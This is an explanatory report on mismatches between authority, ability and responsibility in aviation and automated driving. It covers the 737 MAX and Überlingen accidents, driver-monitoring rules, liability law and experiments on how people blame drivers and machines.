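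The design broke the consistency rule in two ways. With only one sensor, MCAS could not distinguish a real stall from a false reading, so its authority to push the nose down exceeded its ability to determine when to do so. Boeing also relied on pilots to correct MCAS's errors quickly and completely every time, in effect giving them a prospective responsibility that nobody had explained to them. KNKT rejected the possible defence that a runaway stabiliser was a familiar emergency with a memorised procedure, because Boeing had not reintroduced the procedure in MAX training and nothing in the cockpit immediately connected MCAS's movements with it.

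After the crash, Boeing issued a bulletin that directed pilots to this procedure, but information can restore ability only while the crew still have enough time and physical control to use it. The bulletin did not prevent the crash of a second MAX near Addis Ababa in March 2019. A faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS four times while the engines remained at take-off thrust. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the crew eventually could not overcome the nose-down movement with either the column or the electric trim.

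### The Überlingen collision

The crews in the 737 MAX accidents struggled against their own aircraft. In the collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002, one crew could have climbed or descended but had conflicting instructions about which to do. A Russian Tupolev Tu-154M and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet, guided by an air traffic controller in Zurich. Both had a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and advises pilots to climb or descend. When two aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate their advice so that one climbs and the other descends.

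The last minute went as follows, according to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), which the German accident investigation bureau published:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns the 757's crew of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises the 757 to descend faster |
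| 21:35:19 | The 757's crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear them |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction but continued to descend. In the translated cockpit transcript that BFU published, one of them said, "It says 'climb'", and another replied, "He is guiding us down".

The captain of the Tupolev had the authority and the ability to climb. The controller had authority over the traffic but not enough ability to separate it. He was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that his employer had tolerated for years. Without his knowledge, maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert on his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by telephone. Once the Tupolev began to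 descend, the Zurich controller turned back to a third aircraft, unaware that the 757 was descending too.

TCAS had the information the controller lacked, but it was unclear whether its advice took priority over his. The BFU found that the international rules and the manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, so the crew had some reason to follow the controller, even though doing so defeated the coordination between the two TCAS units.

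The crews could probably have avoided the collision if both had followed the same source, whether TCAS or the controller. The Tupolev was 1,110 feet below its original altitude when the aircraft collided, so it would have passed beneath the 757 if the 757's crew had stayed level, as the controller expected. It would have passed above if its own crew had climbed, as TCAS advised. The crews needed a common rule about which source to obey more than they needed better advice.

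In October 2002, BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory whatever the controller said, unless doing so was too dangerous. It later added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management, held that these advisories take precedence over everything except basics such as avoiding the ground. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* notes that ICAO now also ranks TCAS above the controller.

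This ranking gives the decision to whichever source has better information in the final seconds. The pilot can still refuse a dangerous advisory, such as one that would lead into terrain. Responsibility moves away from the controller along with authority. Under ICAO's traffic management procedures, once a pilot leaves the assigned path to follow an advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others that the manoeuvre affects.

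### Finding conflicts with Petri nets

Accident investigators find such conflicts only after an accident. In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) developed a way to look for some of them in a design. Their earlier paper, *What the heck is it doing?*, had modelled two real cases.

A Petri net is a diagram of places joined by transitions. A place represents a possible state, such as "autopilot climbing", and a marker called a token shows which state currently applies. A transition represents an event that moves tokens from one place to another. It can occur, or "fire", only if every place that leads into it holds enough tokens. The method has five steps:

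1. The analyst draws the autopilot's possible states and uses one token to mark its actual state.
2. A second token marks the state that the pilot believes the autopilot is in, as far as one can infer this from the pilot's own actions and the signals the pilot has noticed.
3. When the pilot changes the mode, both tokens move, because the pilot knows about the change and the autopilot responds to it.
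4. When the autopilot changes its own mode, both tokens move if the pilot notices. If the cockpit gives no signal, or the pilot misses it, only the autopilot's token moves.
5. The analyst searches for "dead" transitions, which can never fire again because the tokens they need are in different states.

Suppose the autopilot is holding an altitude and then starts to climb on its own to avoid flying too fast. Its token moves to "climb", but the pilot's stays at "level", so any transition that needs both tokens at "level" is now dead. Dead transitions are a property of the diagram, so the analyst can search for them without knowing the misunderstanding in advance. Pizziol and colleagues considered it hardly feasible to list every possible false belief instead.

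The method covers three kinds of poor design. The autopilot may change mode by itself, it may cancel the pilot's action, or an action may have a second effect the pilot does not know about.

### Testing the predictions

Pizziol and colleagues designed an autopilot based on several real ones, and their analysis found three dead transitions in it. They then put ten light-aircraft pilots, with between 55 and 12,000 hours of flying experience, through all three situations in a motion simulator in Toulouse. The pilots knew the purpose of the experiment, had studied the autopilot's logic, and had successfully handled each situation during an hour of training.

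| What the autopilot did | Pilots who met the conflict | Noticed it | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed instead of levelling off, with another aircraft 600 feet above | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected after a brief overspeed, so the aircraft climbed past its target altitude | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off instead of descending | 9 | 8 | 1 |

These counts come from the individual results. The paper's summary differs by one on how many pilots noticed the first and third conflicts.

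In the first situation, the pilots were busy entering instructions from air traffic control. In the second, they were watching the altimeter because they were close to their target. All of them saw that something was wrong, but half took 18 seconds or more to make a useful response, although they only had to press the autopilot button. This is a control deficit, since the autopilot had stopped flying and the pilot had not yet taken over. In the third situation, only one pilot said he had understood what happened, and the others thought the autopilot had failed.

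The training results are especially relevant to the 737 MAX. These pilots had been told about the automation's behaviour and had practised correcting it less than a day's flying earlier, yet most failed in two of the three situations. Pilots need such information to supervise a system, but it does not guarantee that they will recognise a problem during a busy flight. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) describes another experiment, in which a conflict made operators persist with what they were doing and narrowed their attention, effects that can reduce a person's ability to resolve the conflict.

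The simulator test only partly supports the method. Pizziol and colleagues counted a prediction as confirmed if any pilot failed to resolve the conflict, which is a weak criterion. They also did not test mode changes that the model classed as harmless, so the results do not show that the model can distinguish dangerous changes from safe ones. All the pilots met the situations in the same order, and airline pilots might have done better. The three dead transitions looked equally serious in the diagram, but seven of ten pilots resolved one conflict and only one of nine resolved each of the other two.

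The analysis also depends on what the analyst expects pilots to notice. In the first situation, the display showed the new rate of climb in red, but Pizziol and colleagues assumed that pilots would miss it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily notice MCAS from the aircraft's flight path and the moving trim wheel. An analyst who shared that assumption would have moved both tokens, and the diagram might have shown no conflict. The method would not have helped much at Überlingen either, where the Tupolev's crew knew about both instructions. Finding that conflict required someone to compare the rules and manuals.

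When the method finds a conflict, designers can change the autopilot's logic, improve its signals or train pilots to deal with it. They cannot always change the logic. For example, autopilots disconnect outside the flight envelope because they cannot fly the aircraft there. In such cases, a message explaining why the aircraft has levelled off might help more.

### Flying with one pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. European regulators call this extended minimum-crew operations. Each period alone would last 120 to 150 minutes, compared with a maximum of 45 minutes for the short rests already allowed on two-pilot flights.

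Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) studied the idea for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, they concluded that nobody can currently show that it would be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit throughout. They drew on earlier research, interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments, but manufacturers had not given them details of all the planned equipment.

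Nobody would check a lone pilot's decisions. In one of the experiments, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. A lone pilot might also fall ill. In a simulation study, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot was incapacitated, and Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could detect incapacitation as reliably.

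The mismatch is extreme when the captain is the one asleep, because the captain remains responsible for the flight and keeps final authority over it but cannot exercise that authority. Waking the captain does not immediately solve this, because grogginess after sleep can impair judgement for up to 35 minutes. The simulator experiment found no effect of grogginess on crews' performance, but it had few participants. Rutten and colleagues recommend that a newly woken pilot not fly or take part in decisions at first. Several pilots in the experiments thought this was unrealistic, especially for a captain. Legal responsibility may therefore encourage captains to intervene before they have recovered the ability to do it well.

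Airlines could reduce this mismatch by formally transferring command to the pilot who is awake until the captain has recovered and been briefed. The captain would still answer for earlier decisions, such as going to sleep with storms ahead. This would address the unfairness to the captain, but most of the safety problem would remain because the lone pilot would still have nobody else to catch mistakes.

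The proposal also assumes that the aircraft would follow TCAS advisories automatically while the autopilot is on, so the pilot would only have to monitor the manoeuvre. This would prevent a crew from choosing the wrong instruction, as one crew did at Überlingen, but an unexpected manoeuvre could startle a lone pilot and interrupt other work.

*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. The study used current cockpits as its reference, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025), so its conclusion does not rule out reduced crews in future aircraft. EASA now plans to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors pilots' alertness, and to introduce it first in aircraft that still have two pilots at the controls.

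## Mismatches in automated driving

Mismatches like those in the cockpit also arise in cars. George and colleagues note that most driving automation on sale is Level 2. The driver must supervise a Level 2 system constantly, whereas a Level 3 system prompts the driver to take over when necessary, for example when the car is about to leave its operational design domain, the roads and conditions the system was designed for.

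| | Level 2 | Level 3, driving itself | Level 3, after a prompt to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | The car, and the driver at any time | The car, and the driver at any time | Both, until the handover is complete |
| Who can act | The car in situations it can handle, and the driver if alert and quick enough | The car, and the driver after some delay | The car for a limited time, and the driver once they understand the traffic |
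| Who does act | Mostly the car | The car | The car, then the driver, or possibly nobody |
| Who answers | The driver | Depends on national law | Usually the driver, once the time allowed has run out |
| Where the rule is strained | The driver must correct errors that may leave no time to react | The driver may look away but may still have to notice some failures | The duty to drive may return before the ability does |

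The 2021 edition of SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* defines these levels by the role each party is expected to play, so a Level 2 car remains Level 2 even when the driver who should be supervising it is asleep.

Level 2 drivers have enough authority, because they can override the car whenever they like, but they may lack the ability to intervene effectively. Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that making sure they can is the key to Level 2 safety. Constantly supervising the car can itself weaken this ability. According to Inagaki, the effects include loss of awareness of the road, confusion about what the system is doing, excessive trust and fading skills.

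At Level 3, the driver has fewer duties while the car is driving. Under the 2016 edition of the standard, which Inagaki (2016) summarises, the driver checks that the car is ready, decides when to engage the automation, and must then notice any prompt to take over and respond in time. Drivers may also take over without a prompt, which *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?* (Muslim, Abe and colleagues, 2024) describes as a possible danger. For example, a driver who looks up from a phone and dislikes what the car is doing has the authority to grab the wheel before knowing what is in the next lane.

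### When the driver does not respond

The 2016 definition assumed that the automation would prompt the driver and switch off after an appropriate time. Inagaki and Sheridan objected that some drivers will miss the prompt or be unable to act on it. They compared four versions of the prompt, which Inagaki (2018) sets out in a presentation. In the table, *p* is the probability that the driver takes over, *a* is the benefit if they do, *b* is the benefit if the car handles the situation on its own, and *c* is the loss if nobody is in control.

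| Prompt | If the driver does not respond | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take over within *T* seconds | The automation switches off after *T* seconds | *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c* |
| Take over, and the automation will switch off once you have | The automation keeps control and tries to reach a safe state, such as a stop | *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* |
| Take over within *T* seconds, or refuse | The automation switches off after *T* seconds, but keeps control if the driver refuses | *pa* + *vb* − (1 − *p* − *v*)*c*, where *v* is the probability of refusal |
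| Take over immediately | The automation switches off at once | As for the first, but with lower *p* and *a* |

The second prompt is the best and the fourth is the worst. The second beats the first by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), because the car stays in control if the driver fails to respond, whereas under the first prompt nobody would be in control. The option to refuse is worth *v*(*b* + *c*), because it lets drivers who doubt their ability say so.

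This ranking assumes that drivers are equally likely to respond to the first three prompts, but drivers who know that the car will stop by itself might make less effort to respond. Suppose, hypothetically, that *a* is 1, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 10, and that 95% of drivers respond to the first prompt, giving it an expected value of 0.45. The second prompt is still better, because it would be worth 0.5 even if nobody responded. If *c* were only 1, the first prompt would be worth 0.9, and the second would be better only if more than 80% of drivers responded to it. The case for the second prompt is therefore strongest where an uncontrolled car would do the most harm, such as on a motorway.

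The car could also slow down when it issues the prompt, which would give the driver more time and should raise *p*. With the second prompt, raising *p* helps only if *a* is greater than *b*. If the car would handle the emergency better than the driver, encouraging the driver to take over makes the outcome worse.

Inagaki concluded that Level 3 with the first prompt is irrational. With the second prompt, the system no longer fits the 2016 definition of Level 3, which left the fallback to the driver. It does not fit Level 4 either, because Level 4 does not rely on the driver to respond. The standard had therefore left out a level that its 2014 edition had included as "High Automation".

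The 2021 revision partly addresses this criticism. SAE International said the revision clarified "the possibility of some automated fallback at SAE Level 3", which permits the safer design without requiring it. The UN's rules for automated lane keeping go further and require a safe stop if the driver does not respond, much as Inagaki and Sheridan recommended.

### How a car checks its driver

A Level 2 car has to detect when its driver has stopped supervising, before anything goes wrong. *UN Regulation No 171* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2024) sets out how to do this in its approval rules for "driver control assistance systems", its name for Level 2 systems. The original version took effect in September 2024.

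The regulation leaves all responsibility for controlling the car with the driver. It allows for the possibility that a car may be unable to follow every country's traffic rules, and relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate. The driver must therefore make up for shortcomings that the regulators and the manufacturer already know about.

In return, the regulation requires manufacturers to support the driver's ability. The driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kg. The car's actions, including those caused by faults, must remain controllable, allowing for the driver's reaction time. The car must also monitor whether the driver is disengaged, which the regulation defines as being currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. This is close to a definition of lost ability, but the car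 actually measures the position of the driver's hands, eyes and head.

Many cars check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel by measuring steering torque, the twisting force applied to the wheel. A relaxed driver on a straight road may apply too little torque to register, while a weight hung on the rim may apply enough. Even a perfect hand sensor would not detect that a driver holding the wheel is reading a message.

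Gaze cameras detect that kind of distraction. Under the regulation, looking at the dashboard does not count as watching the road. If the driver looks away while the car is moving faster than 10 km/h, the car must respond within the times below. The distances are for a car travelling at 130 km/h.

| Time since the driver looked away | Required response | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | A request to look at the road | 181 m |
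| 8 seconds | A stronger request, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 seconds | An instruction to take over the steering, or all control, immediately | 469 m |
| 18 seconds | The start of a safe stop | 650 m |

These are upper limits, so manufacturers may choose shorter ones. The limits for hands are longer. The first request may come after 5 seconds, or after 10 if the driver is watching the road, and the safe stop may start 20 seconds after that.

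*New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, by the road safety campaign group the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances away of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Those drivers were steering for themselves, so the figure does not apply directly to cars that keep their own lane. But if the automation fails silently during a four-second glance, the driver-monitoring camera may not warn the driver either.

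Under the regulation, a driver whose eyes return to the road can count as engaged again after as little as 200 milliseconds, although the manufacturer is required to address repeated short glances away. Two hundred milliseconds is long enough to see a lorry ahead, but probably not to work out whether the next lane is free. According to the regulation, current monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", meaning that the driver's mind is elsewhere.

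A prompt response to a warning is better evidence, because it shows that the driver is awake and can follow an instruction. But it does not show that the driver would notice a hazard without a warning, as the drivers in the Delft experiment had to.

The regulation also requires a lockout for drivers who remain disengaged for long periods. They must be unable to reactivate the system until the next time they start the car. Manufacturers must apply the lockout at least when the car has begun more than one safe stop. A driver who ignores every warning but always grabs the wheel just before a safe stop begins might therefore never trigger the minimum lockout. How Tesla's own monitoring and lockout worked became a central question for American regulators.

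Newer versions of the regulation rely more on the camera. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), the amendments let cars start some manoeuvres themselves and let manufacturers omit some hands-on requests. They became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). BMW then became the first manufacturer in Germany to gain approval for a hands-off system under the regulation (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

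A further set of amendments extends system-initiated manoeuvres to ordinary roads. The UN's vehicle forum adopted them in late June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them, so the amendments cannot be binding before late December.

During the negotiations, Norway's representative said the changes might bring assistance too close to automated driving, and China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the chair of the drafting group replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety deficiencies, which does not answer China's question. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) objects that looking at the road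 does not guarantee readiness to intervene, while the driver remains fully legally responsible. The amendments tighten driver monitoring, which Norway welcomed, but even a better camera measures only where the driver is looking.

### Moving responsibility away from the driver

The alternative is to stop holding the driver responsible for what the car does. This makes sense only if the car can drive safely without supervision. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the same UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared validation method. National law still determines who is responsible for a crash.

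The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a legal role, the "user-in-charge", for a person who is in position to control an authorised car but is not doing so because its self-driving feature is engaged. With some exceptions, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. Every authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or developer, which is responsible for how the car drives, as CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains.

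The user-in-charge's immunity does not cover their condition or qualifications, so they must still be sober and hold a licence. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, or leaving the car where it is illegally parked. Nor does it protect someone who deliberately tampers with the equipment to make the feature work where it is not authorised.

The immunity ends if the car has issued a "transition demand", its prompt to take over, and the transition period has run out. But the driver may take over in a situation that the car created, for example if the car follows a lorry too closely and hits it just after the handover. If the collision results from what the car did earlier, under the Act the driver commits no offence unless their driving after the handover fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. The driver is therefore responsible only for what such a driver could have done in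 the time left.

In court, the person claiming immunity generally has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. To do this, they will probably need the car's records, which the manufacturer may hold.

Drivers cannot use the immunity yet. The parts of the Act that took effect on 15 May 2026 mainly concern permits for automated passenger services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. In a summary updated in September 2026, Carrilho gives 2027 as the government's target for full implementation. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) notes that the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is already in force. That Act makes the insurer compensate the victims of a crash that an automated car causes while driving itself.

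Under amendments to Germany's Road Traffic Act that took effect in 2017, a person who switches on a highly automated system remains the legal driver while the car drives itself, but with reduced duties. They may turn their attention away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system prompts them or when they should recognize from obvious circumstances that the system is no longer suitable.

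The second part of that duty is harder to reconcile with permission to look away. A driver who is reading may notice heavy snow or a burst tyre, but is unlikely to notice that the lane markings have disappeared. Whether the driver has breached the duty therefore depends largely on what a court considers obvious. The vehicle's keeper is liable for compensation even without fault, and compulsory insurance normally covers this. The driver can avoid liability by proving they were not at fault.

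Manufacturers can also volunteer to accept liability. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes-Benz gave similar assurances in 2022 about Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. Such a promise can cover the cost of a crash, but it cannot protect a driver from prosecution or change legal duties. Its value also depends on its terms, such as whether it still applies after the car prompts the driver to take over.

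Suppose a driver watching a film misses such a prompt, and the car hits a barrier after the time allowed has run out. In Germany, the driver has probably broken the duty to take over without delay. A manufacturer might argue that its promise had lapsed. In Britain, once the Act is fully in force, the driver will lose the immunity unless the offence results from the car breaching certain conditions of its authorisation.

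## Whom people blame when driver and automation both fail

Other people, including jurors, can still blame a driver whom a statute protects from prosecution. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people blame a driver less when they can see that the driver had little ability to prevent a crash, as the framework by Flemisch's group implies they should.

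### Five versions of one crash

The researchers recruited 250 licensed drivers online and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories about a driver called Robyn. In every story, a partially automated car drives without trouble for a long time, meets a situation it cannot handle and asks Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes. Only Robyn's behaviour beforehand differs:

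| What Robyn was doing | Intended length of distraction | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising the car with full attention | None | None |
| Looking for a podcast | Seconds | Deliberate |
| Wondering what to have for dinner | Seconds | Unintentional |
| Reading news on the car's screen | Minutes | Deliberate |
| Daydreaming about a holiday | Minutes | Unintentional |

Participants rated Robyn's awareness of the situation and ability to take over, each from 0 to 100. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer were for the accident. The researchers deliberately left "responsible" open to legal, causal, moral and role-based interpretations, so a high rating could mean that Robyn deserved blame, caused the crash or neglected a duty.

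In the fitted model, the baseline rating was 78 for Robyn, about 65 points lower for the car and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer. The model's coefficients imply that participants rated a distracted Robyn about 46 points less aware than an attentive one, and about 35 points less able to take over. But they held the distracted Robyn roughly 15 points more responsible. Neither the length of the distraction nor its cause made a detectable difference. The length comparison may have been weak, because the published summary of the daydreaming story says Robyn's attention lapsed for only "a few seconds".

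Lower ability had almost no effect on responsibility. A participant who rated Robyn's ability 10 points lower gave a responsibility rating only about 0.7 points lower, and the 99% confidence interval included zero. Beckers and colleagues also plotted the two ratings against each other, with a diagonal line representing the framework's requirement that responsibility not exceed ability. Many ratings lay above the line, but this is weaker evidence because the scales have no common unit, so a responsibility rating of 80 is not necessarily "more" than an ability rating of 40.

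In the stories, reading the news makes a driver less able to respond, which might excuse the crash, but it is also careless, which should increase blame. The statistical model adjusts for the level of distraction, so its estimate for ability depends largely on differences between people who read similar stories.

Participants' written reasons mostly concerned what the driver was supposed to do. They wrote that the driver should have supervised the car, had chosen to use it, and should have known the manual. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, held the driver less responsible. Of the 250 participants, 201 never or rarely drove a partially automated car.

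### When human and machine make the same mistake

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) compares people and machines that fail in the same way. In its scenarios, a primary driver stays on course towards a pedestrian, and a secondary driver, whose job is to correct the primary driver's errors, fails to swerve. Either could have saved the pedestrian, so the death depended equally on both.

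The first of their five studies had 786 American participants. They rated each driver from 0 to 100 on blameworthiness and on having caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. The preprint, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, gives the averages:

| Primary driver | Secondary driver | Rating for primary | Rating for secondary |
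|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

The machine's blame rating was 11 to 15 points lower when its partner was human. The human's rating was between 73 and 78 whoever the partner was, so most of the blame taken off the machine did not shift to the human. Participants considered humans and machines equally competent, so they probably did not excuse the machine for being less able. When only the secondary driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the primary driver would have missed, participants put most of the blame on the secondary driver, whether human or machine.

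The size of the gap varied greatly between studies:

| Study | Participants in the analysis | Extra blame for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short stories | 786 | 17 points |
| 2. Short stories | 382 | 17 points |
| 3. Choice between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 389 | 4 points |
| 4. Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 11 points |
| 5. Newspaper articles, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 3 points |

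Awad and Levine concluded that jurors might be too lenient with carmakers, and that federal safety standards might therefore work better than lawsuits. Their most representative sample gives this worry little support. The gap in that sample is statistically significant, but it is 3 points on a 100-point scale, which would hardly change a verdict by itself.

All these gaps are far smaller than the one in the Robyn study. One likely reason is that Robyn's car detected its limits and requested help, whereas the machines in these stories did nothing. Participants may have thought that Robyn's car had done what it was supposed to do.

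Other researchers have found the opposite. A team led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University found that people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the driver of a semi-autonomous car (Society for Risk Analysis, *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*). In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for their mistakes.

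Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found that participants blamed whoever had violated a norm, and blamed humans and machines equally for doing so. The three studies, with 628 participants, described humans and machines acting independently in driving, medicine and military decisions. The more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. The humans were not supervising the machines, so people might still place extra blame on supervisors, but the results count against a general tendency to excuse machines.

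### The manual mode

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that having the option to take control is enough to attract blame, even when the person has no time or ability to use it. This might be expected if supervision attracts blame.

*The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes an experiment in which 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car in 2035, safer than a human driver, that swerves into traffic and badly injures two people. Half read that the car could only drive itself, and half read that it also had a manual mode but the owner had chosen the autonomous one. On seven-point scales for moral responsibility, criticism, punishment, anger and liability, participants overall condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They still considered the manufacturer more liable than the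 owner, but less so than when there was no manual mode. The researchers found the same pattern in experiments with a surgical robot, software that reads X-rays and an automated investment program.

In a further experiment, 454 Americans read about an autonomous car that injured a child. When the car had a manual mode, participants saw the owner as more of a cause of the accident and thought more about what the owner could have done differently. Both responses were associated with more blame. Participants blamed the owner even when they had read that the car was less likely to err than a person.

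A manual mode gives the owner authority, but no ability if the owner cannot use it in time. These participants therefore assigned blame according to authority, whereas the consistency rule requires both authority and ability. Designers who add an override to give the human enough authority to be responsible may expose the owner to more blame without making a crash any less likely. Buyers may still want an override. In another of the experiments, most of the 97 participants preferred a car with a manual mode, although it cost 10% more and the car drove better by itself.

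### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal responsibility despite having had limited control. The operator then protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision.

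One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which operators at a nuclear plant shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, and misleading readings made the operators think there was too much water. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with clogged filters. Within two weeks, a Los Angeles Times headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

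Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not on this aircraft. Elish notes that under certification standards an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

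Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses, and the New York Times attributed the harm to a computer mistake. Reporters learned of the accidents only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not have known that anything was wrong. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of being blamed just after a highly publicised accident. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking had been disabled.

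These cases show how early headlines and narrow definitions of a malfunction can lead people to blame operators. Elish chose them to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often this happens. People could also dispute how much blame the operators deserved. The Air France pilots, for example, did make a fatal error.

The experiments can keep the accident the same and change one fact about the human or the machine. The manual-mode results fit the crumple zone idea well, because the owner's blame rises while the manufacturer's falls. The results for equal mistakes fit only partly. The machine received less blame when a human was present, but the human received little extra blame.

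People may also shift blame onto someone other than the operator. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases about generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself, and 36% gave the AI a share. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again. Some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim instead of the company in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. Even a small shift to the victim can matter, because under the doctrine of contributory negligence a victim who is 1% at fault receives nothing.

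### A mistake about ability, or a judgement about duty?

People who blame a driver for a crash that the driver could hardly have avoided may be misjudging the driver's ability to prevent it. Or they may think that the driver accepted a duty to supervise the car and failed to fulfil it. This second judgement is not obviously wrong, because people can accept duties that extend beyond what they control.

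Participants in the Robyn study knew that distraction had made Robyn less able to take over, which rules out the simplest version of the mistake. They may still have overestimated how easy it is to stay attentive for hours while a car drives itself. Beckers and colleagues did not tell them about research on this problem, and they say it is an open question whether doing so would change participants' judgements.

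Participants' comments about manuals and voluntary choices support the duty explanation. People reasoned similarly outside driving in the qualitative study *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), where they faulted users for failing to understand an AI system's limitations. Duty also explains why people don't blame an inattentive driver less for being less able to respond, since the inattention is itself the failure of duty. It explains less well why participants held Robyn about equally responsible for daydreaming and for reading the news, since nobody decides to let their mind wander.

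The results of the manual-mode experiments are harder to explain by a duty to supervise. The owner of a fully autonomous car has presumably not agreed to supervise it, and choosing the safer mode seems sensible. Participants may have assumed that having a manual mode creates a duty to watch, but little in the stories suggested this.

Ability does affect blame in some circumstances. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed both human and machine drivers less for mistakes in novel or complex situations than in simple ones. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a study by Zhai and colleagues in which people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because they thought the humans had less control. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment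 on incorrect high-risk decisions in which blame depended on both a perceived obligation and a perceived capacity to prevent the harm. People may therefore accept inability as an excuse when the situation causes it, but not when the driver's own inattention does.

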